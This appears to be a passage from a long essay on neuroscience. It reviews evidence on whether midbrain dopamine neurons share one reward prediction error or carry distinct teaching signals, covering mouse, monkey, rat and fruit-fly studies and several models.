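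Engelhard and colleagues sorted the neurons by what they responded to, and five groups fitted the data best. Each group responded mainly to one variable during the run, and neurons in all five responded to reward. The groups tended to occupy different parts of the VTA. For example, neurons that responded mainly to movement lay further from the midline and further back. Different parts of the VTA project to different targets, so each target probably receives information about reward and only some of the other variables.

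This breaks the straight-line rule, since two neurons with the same response to water can respond quite differently while the animal is on its way to it. The neurons may be tracking different learned features, and several models reproduce the pattern from a single reward. They might also be tracking speed or position for reasons unrelated to reward. The recordings do not show that each group has its own innate target.

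During the task, the neurons still shared a large source of variation that the measured behaviour did not capture. Behaviour alone explained only about 26% of the variation in an average neuron's activity, and adding the shared activity of the other neurons in view raised this to 51%. This is consistent with the matching fluctuations in the lateral VTA.

The evidence that the neurons' shared response to water was a prediction error is weaker. The response was larger when the mouse had less reason to expect water, either because the trial was hard or because the previous trial had gone badly, but the typical difference was only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The same method showed the classic prediction-error pattern more clearly in a simpler experiment, in which mice heard a tone before most water deliveries.

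### Where the fibres go

In *Rapid signaling in distinct dopaminergic axons during locomotion and reward*, Howe and Dombeck (2016) imaged dopamine fibres at their destination, through a window above the dorsal (upper) striatum, because a recording from a neuron's cell body does not show where its signal goes. The mice ran on a treadmill whenever they liked and received water at unpredictable times.

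The two groups of fibres responded very differently. Of 73 fibres from the SNc, 63 responded to running or water. All 63 were more active during running than at rest, and none responded to water. Of 98 fibres from the medial VTA, 72 responded to running or water. Of these, 53 responded to water and 29 to running, including 10 that responded to both. Some of the VTA fibres that responded to running may have come from the SNc, because the virus that made the neurons glow can spread across the border between the two regions.

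The running signals were brief. In the dorsal striatum as a whole, dopamine fibres became active 100 to 150 milliseconds before a mouse started running. During running, they tended to become active about 200 milliseconds after each burst of acceleration. The same signals appeared in mice that had never received a reward on the treadmill, so expecting water there could not have caused them.

Howe and Dombeck then used light to activate dopamine fibres in the dorsal striatum of seven resting mice. The mice often started to run, sometimes after a single burst of stimulation. The same light had no effect on seven control mice whose fibres were not sensitive to it, and stimulation lower in the striatum did little. This is good evidence that some dopamine signals can affect movement immediately, as well as through learning. Such signals track something other than reward and need not be prediction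 errors.

Howe and Dombeck imaged only axons close to the top surface of the striatum, which receives only part of the SNc's output. When they lowered an optical fibre through the striatum in other mice, the running signal faded with depth and the reward signal grew. This may explain why their results seem to contradict Schultz's. Most of the neurons he recorded in monkeys responded to reward and showed no clear relation to movement.

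Dopamine neurons with different targets also differ in their signals related to choices and the two sides of the body. *Reward and choice encoding in terminals of midbrain dopamine neurons depends on striatal target* (Parker et al., 2016) found classic prediction errors in dopamine neurons that project to the ventral (lower) striatum. Neurons that project to the dorsomedial (upper inner) striatum also responded differently depending on which action the mouse chose.

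Moss, Zatka-Haas and colleagues (2021), in *Dopamine axons in dorsal striatum encode contralateral visual stimuli and choices*, found that dopamine fibres in the dorsal striatum responded to images on the side of the mouse's view opposite the fibres. The responses persisted when the mice had to keep still to earn their reward, and eye movements did not explain them. *Lateralized nigrostriatal dopamine pathway activation promotes early reversal learning* reports that such one-sided activity in dopamine fibres of the dorsomedial striatum helps mice at an early stage of reversal learning, when the choice that earns reward has changed.

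A signal that depends on left and right cannot be the same number sent everywhere, but it could still be part of a reward prediction error. Each half of the brain deals mainly with the opposite side of the world, so dopamine neurons on the two sides may receive different parts of the same prediction.

### Genetic types of dopamine neuron

Differences between targets could mean that the neurons themselves are of different kinds. In *Unique functional responses differentially map onto genetic subtypes of dopamine neurons*, Azcorra, Gaertner and colleagues (2023) measured which genes were active in more than 12,000 dopamine neurons. They identified a new subtype in the SNc, marked by the gene *Anxa1*, and compared it with two known subtypes marked by *Calb1* and *Vglut2*.

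The researchers made one subtype glow at a time and recorded from its nerve fibres in the striatum with fibre photometry, in which an optical fibre collects the combined light from a small volume of tissue. Each sample size is therefore a number of recordings, and each recording averages over many nerve fibres. The mice ran freely on a treadmill and received unexpected drops of water or puffs of air to the face. The responses below are average changes in brightness, in arbitrary units.

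| Subtype | Recordings with water | Response to water | Response to air puff | Most active when the mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Calb1* | 17, from 8 mice | +12.4 | +5.3 | slows down |
| *Vglut2* | 28, from 11 mice | +7.9 | +15.8 | slows down |
| *Anxa1* | 51, from 8 mice | −0.5 (no significant response) | −3.7 | speeds up |

If all three subtypes carried the same signal at different strengths, the ratio of the puff response to the water response would be the same in each. The ratio is about 0.4 for *Calb1* and 2 for *Vglut2*, and overall differences in brightness between the subtypes don't affect it. Activity in the *Anxa1* fibres dipped at the puff but did not detectably change in response to water, and rescaling the same signal can't produce that pattern either.

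The *Calb1* subtype looks most like the classic dopamine neuron, because it alone responded detectably more to a large drop of water than to a small one. But it also fired in response to puffs of air, when an overall reward prediction error should have dipped. The water and air valves both clicked, so the mice may briefly have mistaken one for the other, but that would not easily explain why the *Vglut2* fibres responded twice as strongly to air as to water. Azcorra and colleagues showed that *Calb1* fibres are sensitive to reward size, but they did not test for the prediction error itself, because they did not compare expected with unexpected water.

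The fibres' responses closely matched their genetic subtypes. When an algorithm sorted 43 recordings into three groups using only their responses to movement, water and air, it put 39 in the group matching their genetic subtype. The *Calb1* and *Anxa1* fibres responded differently even where they overlapped in the striatum, so location alone did not explain the difference. Azcorra and colleagues suggest that earlier experimenters disagreed partly because they had recorded from different subtypes without knowing it. Howe and Dombeck, for example, recorded SNc fibres in an area that *Anxa1* fibres supply heavily, and those fibres responded as *Anxa1* fibres do.

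A genetic difference doesn't by itself show that a neuron has an innate target of its own. Genes help determine where a neuron sends its fibres and which inputs it receives, so they could also determine which learned features reach it. The missing response to water is harder to explain this way, because in the feature-specific model the reward itself reaches every dopamine neuron. The *Anxa1* neurons seem to be doing something else, perhaps helping control movement.

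Photometry averages over many fibres, so it could hide further variety within each subtype. Fewer than 10% of the *Anxa1* recordings showed a small rise after water, about as many as expected by chance. Some of these recordings may also have included a few neurons of another type.

### Responses to unpleasant events

In a separate line of work, Lammel, Hetzel and colleagues (2008), in *Unique Properties of Mesoprefrontal Neurons within a Dual Mesocorticolimbic Dopamine System*, distinguished groups of dopamine neurons by where they project and by the properties of the cells themselves. The neurons that project to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, were among those that stood out. This was an early sign that some VTA neurons are unconventional, but it did not show that they carry a different signal, because cells with different properties could send the same signal at different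 strengths.

Later work from Lammel's laboratory examined what dopamine neurons signal. *A Neural Circuit Mechanism for Encoding Aversive Stimuli* (de Jong, Afjei and colleagues, 2019) identified a subtype of dopamine neurons that encodes cues for unpleasant events. These neurons belong to the mesolimbic system, which runs from the VTA to targets such as the nucleus accumbens. *Aversion hot spots in the dopamine system* (Verharen, Zhu and Lammel, 2020) reviewed further evidence that, contrary to the classic theory, unpleasant events excite some dopamine pathways.

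The response can also depend on how far learning has progressed. Neuroscience News' *Your Brain Learns From Fear, Thanks to Dopamine* describes Northwestern University research on animals learning to avoid danger. In the nucleus accumbens, dopamine in the ventromedial shell, part of the outer region, responded early in learning, while dopamine in the core was more important for predicting threats over the long term. Measuring a neuron's response to a single puff of air would not reveal such a change.

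A dopamine neuron might fire a burst at something unpleasant for several reasons. It might respond to anything new or striking, as Menegas and colleagues found for dopamine fibres in the tail of the striatum. It might carry an error signal for one bodily reaction, as Byrnes's framework predicts for some neurons. Or it might send a reward signal to one part of the brain for detecting the danger. A burst at a harmless cue that predicts the event is evidence against a simple response to physical force, but it is consistent with all three explanations.

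*Midbrain dopamine neurons signal aversion in a reward-context-dependent manner* reports that dopamine responses to unpleasant events also depend on how much reward the setting offers. A neuron classified as excited by such events in one task may therefore respond differently in another. Where reward was scarce, the 37 neurons examined still fired more, on average, for unexpected than for expected water, so the reward signal was intact in the same kind of setting that changed the response to unpleasant events.

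### How uniform and varied results fit together

A simple task can hide differences between neurons. Suppose one neuron's activity is 2δ plus the animal's speed, and another's is δ plus its position, where δ is the reward prediction error. If the animal sits still, its speed and position don't change, so every rise or fall in the first neuron is twice that in the second, and the two appear to carry the same signal at different strengths. When the animal runs through a maze, speed and position vary, so the two neurons' activity no longer changes in proportion, even though the formulas are the same as before.

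This could reconcile the results from the lateral VTA with those from the virtual maze. Neurons in the maze task responded most alike after the reward arrived, when the two tasks were most similar.

Task complexity cannot be the whole explanation, though, and the choice of neurons must matter too. A treadmill with occasional water and puffs of air is hardly more demanding than the odour task, yet it was enough to show that *Anxa1* neurons do not respond to water. Eshel and colleagues concentrated on neurons with brief responses to reward, so they would have left out any dopamine neuron that ignored reward.

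A complex task can also make a real reward signal harder to detect. *Memory-specific encoding activities of the ventral tegmental area dopamine and GABA neurons* found no strong sign of reward prediction errors while animals performed a task in a T-shaped maze. It suggests that the neurons' responses to other parts of the task may have masked the error signal.

### Calcium, release and movement

Most of the evidence for variety comes from calcium imaging, which measures firing indirectly, through the brightness of a fluorescent protein. According to Howe and Dombeck, the protein brightens over about 50 to 70 milliseconds after a short burst of spikes, then fades over another 150 to 250 milliseconds. The method cannot reliably detect a single spike in a single fibre, and it could miss small, slow changes in firing.

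When Eshel and colleagues recorded spikes, they saw an early peak that did not depend on the size of the reward, followed by a second peak that did. Calcium imaging may blur the two together, so some of the uniform response to water in the virtual maze could be a brief reaction to any noticeable event.

Differences between dopamine neurons also appear in recordings of their firing, not only in calcium imaging. In *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) found that firing varied between neurons while animals learned associations. Individual neurons combined reward with aspects of behaviour, and how they encoded reward depended on which part of the striatum they projected to. The modest departure from the classic theory, in which neurons respond differently to the same reward, may therefore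 occur alongside the larger ones.

Firing also doesn't fully predict how much dopamine the target receives. Neurons in the striatum that release acetylcholine can make dopamine fibres release dopamine without a spike from the cell body. In the core of the nucleus accumbens, researchers have seen dopamine release rise and fall with the expectation of reward while firing in the VTA did not.

Azcorra and colleagues point out that such a mismatch could arise if the cell bodies and the fibres belong to different neurons. They recorded from both ends of the SNc's pathway at once. The correlation between the two ends averaged 0.37 when all dopamine neurons glowed, and was between 0.58 and 0.67 when only one subtype did. This suggests that much of the mismatch in their recordings came from mixing subtypes, but they did not test the pathway from the VTA to the accumbens core.

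Experimenters can instead use sensors that light up when dopamine binds to them. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* reports that readings from these sensors broadly agree with recordings of firing when an unexpected reward arrives, at least in the ventral striatum. However, the sensors detect dopamine from every nearby fibre, so they cannot separate subtypes whose fibres overlap. Target regions also differ in their dopamine receptors and in how quickly they clear dopamine, so even identical firing could have different effects.

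An apparent response to water or an air puff could really be a response to movement, because a mouse stops to lick when it receives water and may flinch or slow down when it feels a puff. Azcorra and colleagues found that *Calb1* and *Vglut2* fibres responded just as strongly to water when the mouse was already at rest. Movement is harder to rule out in the virtual maze, because speed, position and the expectation of reward can all change together as the mouse approaches the end of the stem. Animals also tend to move more vigorously when they expect something good, so a neuron that seems to track speed may partly be tracking value.

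Dopamine activity that tracks an animal's position may also reflect only reward prediction error. *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal phasic and ramping reward prediction error* describes mice that ran along a virtual corridor towards a hidden reward zone, which they had to locate from what they had passed and how far they had run. Dopamine activity rose gradually during the approach, and the paper interprets this rise as a reward prediction error. This could happen if each new view showed the mouse that it was slightly closer to the reward than it had estimated. The mouse would then have a series of small good surprises, and its dopamine activity would rise with position even if the neurons signalled only reward prediction error.

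## Can one reward produce many different dopamine signals?

Small errors in predicting a single reward could make dopamine activity rise with an animal's position along a corridor. A single reward might also produce other differences between dopamine neurons, without many innate teaching signals, if each neuron compared that reward with a different part of what the animal expects.

### Splitting the expectation

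The main theory of this kind is the feature-specific model, in which each dopamine neuron reports the error for its own subset of learned features. If N channels share the reward equally, the error in channel *i* is

δᵢ = r/N + γVᵢ(next) − Vᵢ(now)

where Vᵢ is the part of the total value that comes from that channel's features. Adding up all the channels gives r + γV(next) − V(now), which is the ordinary TD error.

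For example, an animal might learn that juice follows a light 60% of the time, and that a tone joins the light only when juice is coming. Otherwise, the light turns off without a tone or juice. If the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting, the light alone is worth 0.6 and the two cues together are worth 1, so the tone contributes 0.4. One channel receives the light's contribution, the other receives the tone's, and each receives half of the reward.

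| Event | Light channel | Tone channel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light comes on | +0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |
| Tone comes on | 0 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Light goes off without a tone | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Juice arrives after both cues | 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 | 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.1 | 0 |
| Juice fails to arrive after both cues | −0.6 | −0.4 | −1 |
| Juice arrives without any cue | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |

The two channels carry very different signals while the animal waits, but they respond equally to a surprise drop of juice. Engelhard and colleagues found a similar contrast in their virtual maze, and the feature-specific model reproduces it in simulations of a task like theirs.

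The model also predicts that expectation affects some neurons more than others. In the example, expected juice slightly lowers activity in the light channel and slightly raises it in the tone channel. Eshel and colleagues found no such pattern in their odour task. The model is consistent with their result if every channel received a similar share of the odour's contribution, which is plausible when a task has only one kind of cue.

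That flexibility is also a weakness, because the model can fit almost any mixture of responses before the reward if researchers decide which features reach which neuron after seeing the data. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* suggests a way to limit the choice. If a region of the striatum sends its output mainly to the dopamine neurons that project back to it, those neurons should respond to the same features as the region does. The dorsomedial striatum fits this prediction so far. It receives input from the visual cortex, and both the region and its dopamine fibres respond to images before training.

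In the paper's own experiment, mice earned sugar water by turning a wheel to centre a striped pattern that appeared on the left or right of a screen. Before training, the researchers showed the patterns without rewards. Dopamine fibres in the dorsomedial striatum already responded to patterns on the opposite side of the screen, more strongly when the contrast was high, and the response did not fade over 25 presentations of each pattern. Mice with larger responses later became more sensitive to patterns on that side. Stimulating the fibres while a pattern was on the screen also improved performance on that side.

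In the formula, a response before any reward means that Vᵢ did not start at zero. A nonzero starting value could help an animal learn, because most of what it sees in a new task has nothing to do with reward. But the paper also notes that the early responses might come from the superior colliculus, which Byrnes counts as part of the Steering Subsystem. The variety would then have an innate source, even if every neuron received the same reward.

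Recombining the channels is another difficulty. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) explains that the feature-specific model uses the combined error to train a single estimate of value. If each channel learned only from its own error, a light that always came before juice would end up with a value of 0.5 instead of 1, because its channel receives only half of the reward. Striatal neurons therefore need dopamine from neurons that carry a good mixture of features.

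It is not clear that each part of the striatum receives dopamine signals about a wide mix of features. Millidge and colleagues cite a measurement that the fibres of one dopamine neuron cover, on average, 2.7% of the striatum on one side of the brain, concentrated in one region. They also cite an estimate that dopamine is strong enough to activate receptors only within about a thousandth of a millimetre of where it is released. The fibres of many neurons must overlap at any one place, but those neurons may all carry signals about similar features.

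### Splitting the reward

Millidge and colleagues' own model, called reward bases, divides the reward by type. The brain keeps separate track of food, water and perhaps other things, and learns a separate value for each:

δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(next) − Vᵢ(now)

Here rᵢ is the amount of one type of reward. To decide what to do, the animal adds up the separate values after multiplying each by its current need, mᵢ:

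V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

The error formula differs from the feature-specific one only in its first term, where rᵢ replaces an equal share of the whole reward. But Vᵢ here means how much of one type of reward all the features together predict, rather than what certain features contribute to the total value.

If the animal's needs never changed, both models would produce the same total value and the same behaviour, but their dopamine neurons would still signal different errors. Suppose an animal that is both hungry and thirsty unexpectedly receives water worth 1. In a feature-specific model with two channels, both errors are +0.5, as they would be for food worth 1. With reward bases, the water error is +1 and the food error is 0.

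The models differ further when an animal's needs change. A hungry animal might learn that a picture means food, then eat its fill and become thirsty. Food is now worth 0 to it, and water is worth 1.

| First event after the change | Feature-specific model | Reward bases | Reward bases with errors scaled by need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food picture appears | Burst, as before | Food neurons burst, but the picture's total value is now zero | No response |
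| Unexpected food | No response | Food neurons burst | No response |
| Unexpected water | All neurons burst | Water neurons burst | Water neurons burst |

In the feature-specific model, the picture keeps its old value until the animal has an experience that corrects it. In the basic reward-bases model, the animal loses interest at once, but its food neurons respond as though nothing had changed. The basic version did not fit the evidence, so Millidge and colleagues added the version in the last column, which multiplies each error by the current need. In one experiment they cite, animals were trained on a food cue while full. In later tests, their dopamine neurons responded to the food and not to the cue, as if the animals had learned nothing.

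In a study that also fits the last column, rats pressed one lever for food and another for a sugar solution, and the experimenters then let them fill up on one of the two. When the lever for that reward next appeared, dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens rose less than it did for the other lever. The difference was there on the first trial, before the rats could learn from a disappointing reward.

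Neither the ordinary TD formula nor the plain feature-specific model can explain a change that comes before any new experience. However, the measurement combined dopamine from many fibres, so it shows that the total changed with need but does not establish that different neurons handled food and sugar. The rats might also have used their knowledge of the levers to infer that one now led to something they did not want.

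Millidge and colleagues apply their model to the salt-deprived rats that Byrnes discusses, and their explanation is close to his. In the model, the rats had learned how much salt each lever predicted, and the sudden need for salt changed mᵢ from negative to positive. The researchers suggest that the hypothalamus could compute this need by comparing the body's salt level with a fixed target. Their model supports Byrnes's idea of several innate signals, each with its own learned predictor, but it doesn't cover his visceral Thought Assessors, whose targets don't have to be rewards. Millidge and colleagues also allow that the brain might learn some of its reward types.

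### Juice and banana

Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 19 neurons from one monkey to test whether individual dopamine neurons favour one type of reward. They knew of no other published experiment that had recorded single neurons while animals saw cues for different types of reward. The monkey saw one of five pictures, each standing for a certain amount of juice or banana, and received that reward 1.5 seconds later. Its earlier choices had shown how much it liked each reward, and the largest portions of juice and banana were its two favourites.

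The correlation between the neurons' responses to the picture for the large juice and their responses to the picture for the large banana was close to zero and slightly negative. If every neuron carried the same error at a different strength, neurons that responded strongly to one picture should also have responded strongly to the other. Two neurons clearly reduced their firing in response to the banana picture. All 19 neurons fired more for rewards the monkey liked more, but in 7 of them the size of this effect depended on whether the reward was juice or banana. When the researchers shuffled the reward labels 1,000 times, no shuffle produced as many as 7 such neurons.

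Most of the neurons responded to some mixture of the two rewards. This rules out the simplest version of the theory, in which each dopamine neuron responds to only one type of reward, at least for this monkey. Millidge and colleagues simulated a network to test whether mixed signals would disrupt learning. Each dopamine neuron received a random combination of food and juice errors and sent it to random striatal neurons. During training, striatal neurons came to project more strongly to the dopamine neurons that influenced them, and the network learned nearly the right value for every picture under both kinds of need. A brain could therefore use several innate teaching signals without a separate group of dopamine neurons for each.

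The recordings do not decide between the two formulas, however, because the analysis used responses to the pictures, not to the rewards. The formulas differ only in the reward term, r/N or rᵢ, which is zero when a picture appears. Under the feature-specific model, the pictures could produce this same mixture if some neurons received input from learned features related to juice and others from features related to banana. Millidge and colleagues checked whether neurons just preferred certain pictures, and found this a less parsimonious explanation of the firing. That check does not rule out a learned "banana" feature that several pictures activate.

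Unexpected food and water would be a better test. Millidge and colleagues cite a study in which food and water put into animals' stomachs increased firing in different dopamine neurons. Different responses to the rewards themselves are harder to reconcile with a common r. But the changes in firing were slow, and the brief errors in the formulas may not follow the same pattern.

### Different expectations of the same reward

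Dopamine neurons could also differ because the brain makes several estimates of one reward. In distributional learning, some predictors are optimistic and others pessimistic, like those in the enzyme example that settled at 9, 7.5 and 5. If those predictors were estimating the value of juice, a drop worth 8 would produce errors of −1, +0.5 and +3. The same drop would make some dopamine neurons dip and others burst, even though the brain has only one reward.

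Predictors this far apart would give dopamine neurons different thresholds. Eshel and colleagues' recordings are evidence against this, though a small spread could have gone unnoticed among 40 neurons. Distributional learning also does not account for the type of reward, as Millidge and colleagues point out, so it cannot explain why a rat's dopamine response to a food lever should fall when the rat is full. The two theories are compatible, since a brain could learn one range of outcomes for food and another for water.

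Estimates of the same reward can also differ in how much they discount delay. Suppose two predictors have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 per second. For a reward of 1 that is one second away, the first predicts a value of 0.9 and the second predicts 0.5. For a reward of 2 that is 7.6 seconds away, the first also predicts 0.9, but the second predicts only about 0.01. The first prediction alone therefore can't distinguish the two cases, but with both predictions a brain can work out the size of the reward and the delay.

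Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, looked for such differences in 50 dopamine neurons from eight mice. The mice smelled one of four odours, each followed by water after a different delay (0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds). Some neurons responded much less to odours that signalled longer delays, while others responded only a little less. The researchers estimated a discount factor for each neuron, then used the neurons' combined responses to estimate roughly when the mouse expected the water. These estimates were less accurate when the researchers assumed that all the neurons had the same discount factor.

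The cells' discount factors were correlated across two tasks, which suggests that they are a lasting property of each cell. Having different discount factors might also explain why people and animals care more about the first few seconds of waiting than about later ones. A single discount factor would reduce the value of a reward by the same fraction for every extra second. Averaging the two predictors above makes the value fall by 30% over the first second of delay, but by only 10% between nine seconds and ten.

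Using more than one discount factor could also have practical benefits. In a 2023 version of the paper, Masset and colleagues simulated an agent in a maze with two forks, where small random rewards could distract it from large ones. Far-sighted estimates worked better at the first fork and short-sighted ones at the second. After a little experience, the agent chose correctly at most 83% of the time with one discount factor and 94% with two.

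A dopamine neuron's signal may depend on where the neuron is. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals between presumed dopamine neurons and presumed striatal projection neurons in behaving monkeys* found that the activity of dopamine neurons in the lower, inner part of the midbrain reflected rewards further in the future than the activity of those in the upper, outer part. The best-fitting discount factor was 0.66 for an example neuron from the first area and 0 for one from the second, which means that the second neuron's activity reflected only the immediate reward.

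Differences in discounting break the straight-line rule, because two neurons' responses to cues for early and late rewards are no longer proportional. But they change the classic theory only modestly. All the neurons still receive the same r, and discounting doesn't affect the response to an unexpected reward when it arrives. Differences in discounting also would not make one neuron respond to water and another to running.

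### Errors about flavours, lights and tones

A bolder proposal is that dopamine also signals errors in predicting things other than reward. The TD formula allows this with little change. An animal could predict how often a tone will sound in the near future, and the error would be

δ(tone) = tone + γM(next) − M(now)

where "tone" is 1 if the tone sounds and 0 if it does not, and M is the discounted amount of tone still to come. If the brain had such a prediction for every situation it might enter, it could multiply each one by that situation's current reward to get the total value. This is a successor representation. It lets an animal react at once when hunger turns to thirst, as reward bases do, but without a separate innate teacher for each type of reward. The cost is memory. In a simulated room of 36 squares with three types of object, Millidge and colleagues' model stored 108 numbers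 and a successor representation stored 1,296, with about equal success in the task.

*Dopaminergic prediction errors in the ventral tegmental area reflect a multithreaded predictive model* (Takahashi, Stalnaker and colleagues, 2023) tested whether dopamine prediction errors depend on more than the amount and timing of reward. Rats poked their noses into one of two wells for a drop of chocolate or vanilla milk, which they liked equally. The milk came after half a second in one well and three seconds in the other, and a drop of water always followed at five seconds. The researchers occasionally swapped the delays between the wells, and in some of these swaps they also changed the flavours.

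The dopamine neurons fired when milk that used to come at three seconds came early. If the flavour was the same, their firing did not dip at three seconds, as though the rats had realized the milk had already come. If the flavour was new, firing did dip at three seconds, and the rats licked more at that time, as though they still expected the old flavour. The water at five seconds stayed fairly well predicted in both cases.

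A single chain of predictions cannot produce this pattern. If nothing cancels an expectation, the chain predicts a dip at three seconds whether or not the flavour has changed. If early milk cancels every expectation, the chain predicts a large surprise when the water arrives. Takahashi and colleagues tried four single-chain models and none reproduced the pattern, but a model with a separate chain for each expected reward did.

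The result shows that the brain makes separate predictions, but not that it sends separate dopamine signals. On average, the 120 neurons in the analysis responded about equally to early chocolate and early vanilla. Each chain could predict an amount of ordinary reward, and the neurons could add up the errors. The dip after a change of flavour also appeared only on the first trial.

Dopamine neurons respond to a change of flavour alone. Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus*, recorded from rats that received either extra drops or an unexpected flavour. The neurons briefly fired more in both cases. The responses to flavour depended on the orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus, which Byrnes places in the Learning Subsystem, so at least some of the variety seems to come from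 learned predictions. Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019) reported in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* that the pattern of activity across a group of neurons carries information about what the error concerned.

Food was present in all of these experiments, so reward could still have played some part. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, used neutral cues to avoid this problem. Animals first learned that one neutral cue followed another, and only later learned that one of the cues predicted a reward. In the first phase, dopamine in the accumbens core and the dorsomedial striatum reflected errors in predicting the neutral cues. The same recording sites later showed ordinary reward prediction errors, and the researchers could distinguish the early signals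 from responses to novelty or to striking stimuli.

Any theory based only on reward has difficulty explaining this. If nothing in the first phase has any value, then r and V are zero for every channel, and so is every error, even when the reward is divided by type. The results do not favour Byrnes's framework in particular either, because a neutral cue has no obvious innate target.

### How far prediction errors can stretch

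Many neuroscientists would rather extend the prediction error theory than replace it. In *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) argue that a suitably generalized prediction error can explain why dopamine ramps up as an animal approaches a reward, why it responds to sensations and movements, and how it influences the choice of actions.

Ramps show how small the change can be. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no reward until the end, the error at each step is 0.9V(next) − V(now), where V is the animal's estimate of future reward. If the estimates on the way to food are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, the errors are +0.08, +0.16 and +0.32. Ordinary learning would eventually flatten this ramp, so the explanation needs something to keep the estimates curved. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes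 one proposal, in which value depends on a distorted measure of how close the goal is.

Recent work supports the core of the theory. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) varied how reliably a cue predicted reward. A commentary on their results, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), concludes that dopamine still followed TD errors, provided that those errors were calculated from what the animal believed was happening in the task.

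*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) provides the other evidence, which concerns the wiring. It describes experiments on a loop between the lateral part of the nucleus accumbens and the dopamine neurons that project to it. When the researchers stimulated certain striatal neurons for a long time, dopamine activity settled below its resting level, and faster stimulation lowered it further. The TD formula predicts this. If value stays at 1 and γ is 0.9, the error at each step is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and if value stays at 2, the error is −0.2.

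The circuit therefore seems to compare a prediction with the one before it, as the formula requires. The feature-specific model, reward bases and Byrnes's long-term predictors all include this comparison, so this result does not distinguish between them. The experiment shows that a local loop can calculate an error, but not whether every loop receives the same reward or target.

If the theory lets dopamine carry an error about anything an animal might predict, a response to almost any unexpected event will fit. The theory can be tested only if researchers say in advance what a neuron predicts, and then check that its activity falls when the predicted thing fails to happen. Gershman and colleagues themselves accept that some findings seem to need a fundamentally different kind of explanation. Dudhabhate and Costa include learning without any reward among such findings, along with evidence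 that dopamine affects how readily an animal learns about a stimulus.

### What a single reward leaves unexplained

The feature-specific model explains the variety in the virtual maze well, and it could also explain why some dopamine fibres respond to images on only one side. Different discount factors add variety that the maze task could not have revealed. A single reward may therefore be enough to produce a large share of the differences between VTA neurons. This fits Dudhabhate and Costa's view that the classic signal is clearest in the pathway from the VTA to the ventral striatum.

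The SNc fibres that did not respond to water are harder to explain. The model could set these neurons' share of the reward to zero, so that their activity depended entirely on learned value, γVᵢ(next) − Vᵢ(now). But running should have had little learned value for the mice that had never received a reward on Howe and Dombeck's treadmill, and these mice's fibres carried the same running signals.

Bursts at unpleasant events, such as the *Vglut2* fibres' response to puffs of air, are also a problem for the single-reward account, because a negative r pushes every channel down. A separate threat channel with its own rᵢ would explain them, but so would a general response to anything striking. An innate teacher is only one possible explanation for the running signals, since some of them may help start a movement rather than drive learning.

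## Do innate circuits supply the different signals?

If innate circuits supply the dopamine signals that a single reward cannot produce, each signal must come from a circuit that genes specify and reach the circuit whose output it can correct. A flinch signal, for example, should start with brainstem neurons that detect a blow to the face and end at the neurons that learn when to flinch. The evidence from fruit flies comes closest to meeting both conditions, while the evidence from birds and mice usually meets one better than the other.

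### Many teachers in the fruit fly

Flies learn which smells go with reward or punishment mainly in the mushroom body, a structure found in each half of the brain. On each side, about 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells represent what the fly senses, mostly smells. Each Kenyon cell receives input from about six neurons and fires only when several of them are active at once, so any one smell activates a small percentage of the cells. The Kenyon cells' fibres run in parallel bundles past output neurons, which make the fly approach or avoid something.

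*The neuronal architecture of the mushroom body provides a logic for associative learning* (Aso, Hattori and colleagues, 2014) describes how the fruit fly's mushroom body divides into 15 compartments, each with its own output neurons and dopamine supply. *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function* (Li, Lindsey and colleagues, 2020) uses electron microscopy to trace the connections between mushroom body neurons in one adult female. It reports 158 dopamine neurons of about 20 types. Some types respond to reward and others to punishment, novelty or the fly's own activity.

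When a Kenyon cell and a compartment's dopamine neurons are active together, the Kenyon cell's connections to that compartment's output neurons usually weaken. Suppose a smell drives one output neuron for approach and one for avoidance, each with a strength of 10. If the fly gets a shock while smelling it, dopamine neurons fire in the approach compartment, and the smell's drive for approach falls to 4. The drive for avoidance is now stronger by 6, so the fly avoids the smell. A different smell activates mostly different Kenyon cells, so the fly still likes it as much as before.

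Byrnes had proposed something similar for mammals before a friend told him about this system. In *Dopamine-supervised learning in mammals & fruit flies* (2021), he calls it crystal-clear evidence that dopamine can act as a supervisory signal, with a separate signal for each output. The learning rule alone does not show this, because it would suit a circuit that predicts reward as well as one that receives the right answers. The rule depends on the smell and the dopamine, regardless of what the output neuron was doing, and a value prediction also needs correcting whatever the animal did.

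His better example is a compartment that deals with novelty. Its output neuron triggers an alerting response, and its dopamine neuron in effect signals that no alert was needed. If the output neuron also drives the dopamine neuron, a new smell triggers both the alert and a release of dopamine, which weakens the smell's connections. After a few exposures the fly no longer reacts. Something must slowly restore the connections, or the fly would eventually stop reacting to anything. Here dopamine trains one particular reaction, regardless of how good or bad the smell is.

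For every pair of compartments, Li and colleagues also measured how similar the inputs to the dopamine neurons were and how similar the targets of the output neurons were. Pairs with more similar inputs tended to have more similar targets. Compartments that influence similar behaviour therefore tend to learn from dopamine neurons with similar sources of information, as Byrnes's framework requires. To repeat the test in a mouse, researchers would need an equally detailed map of the loops between the forebrain and the midbrain.

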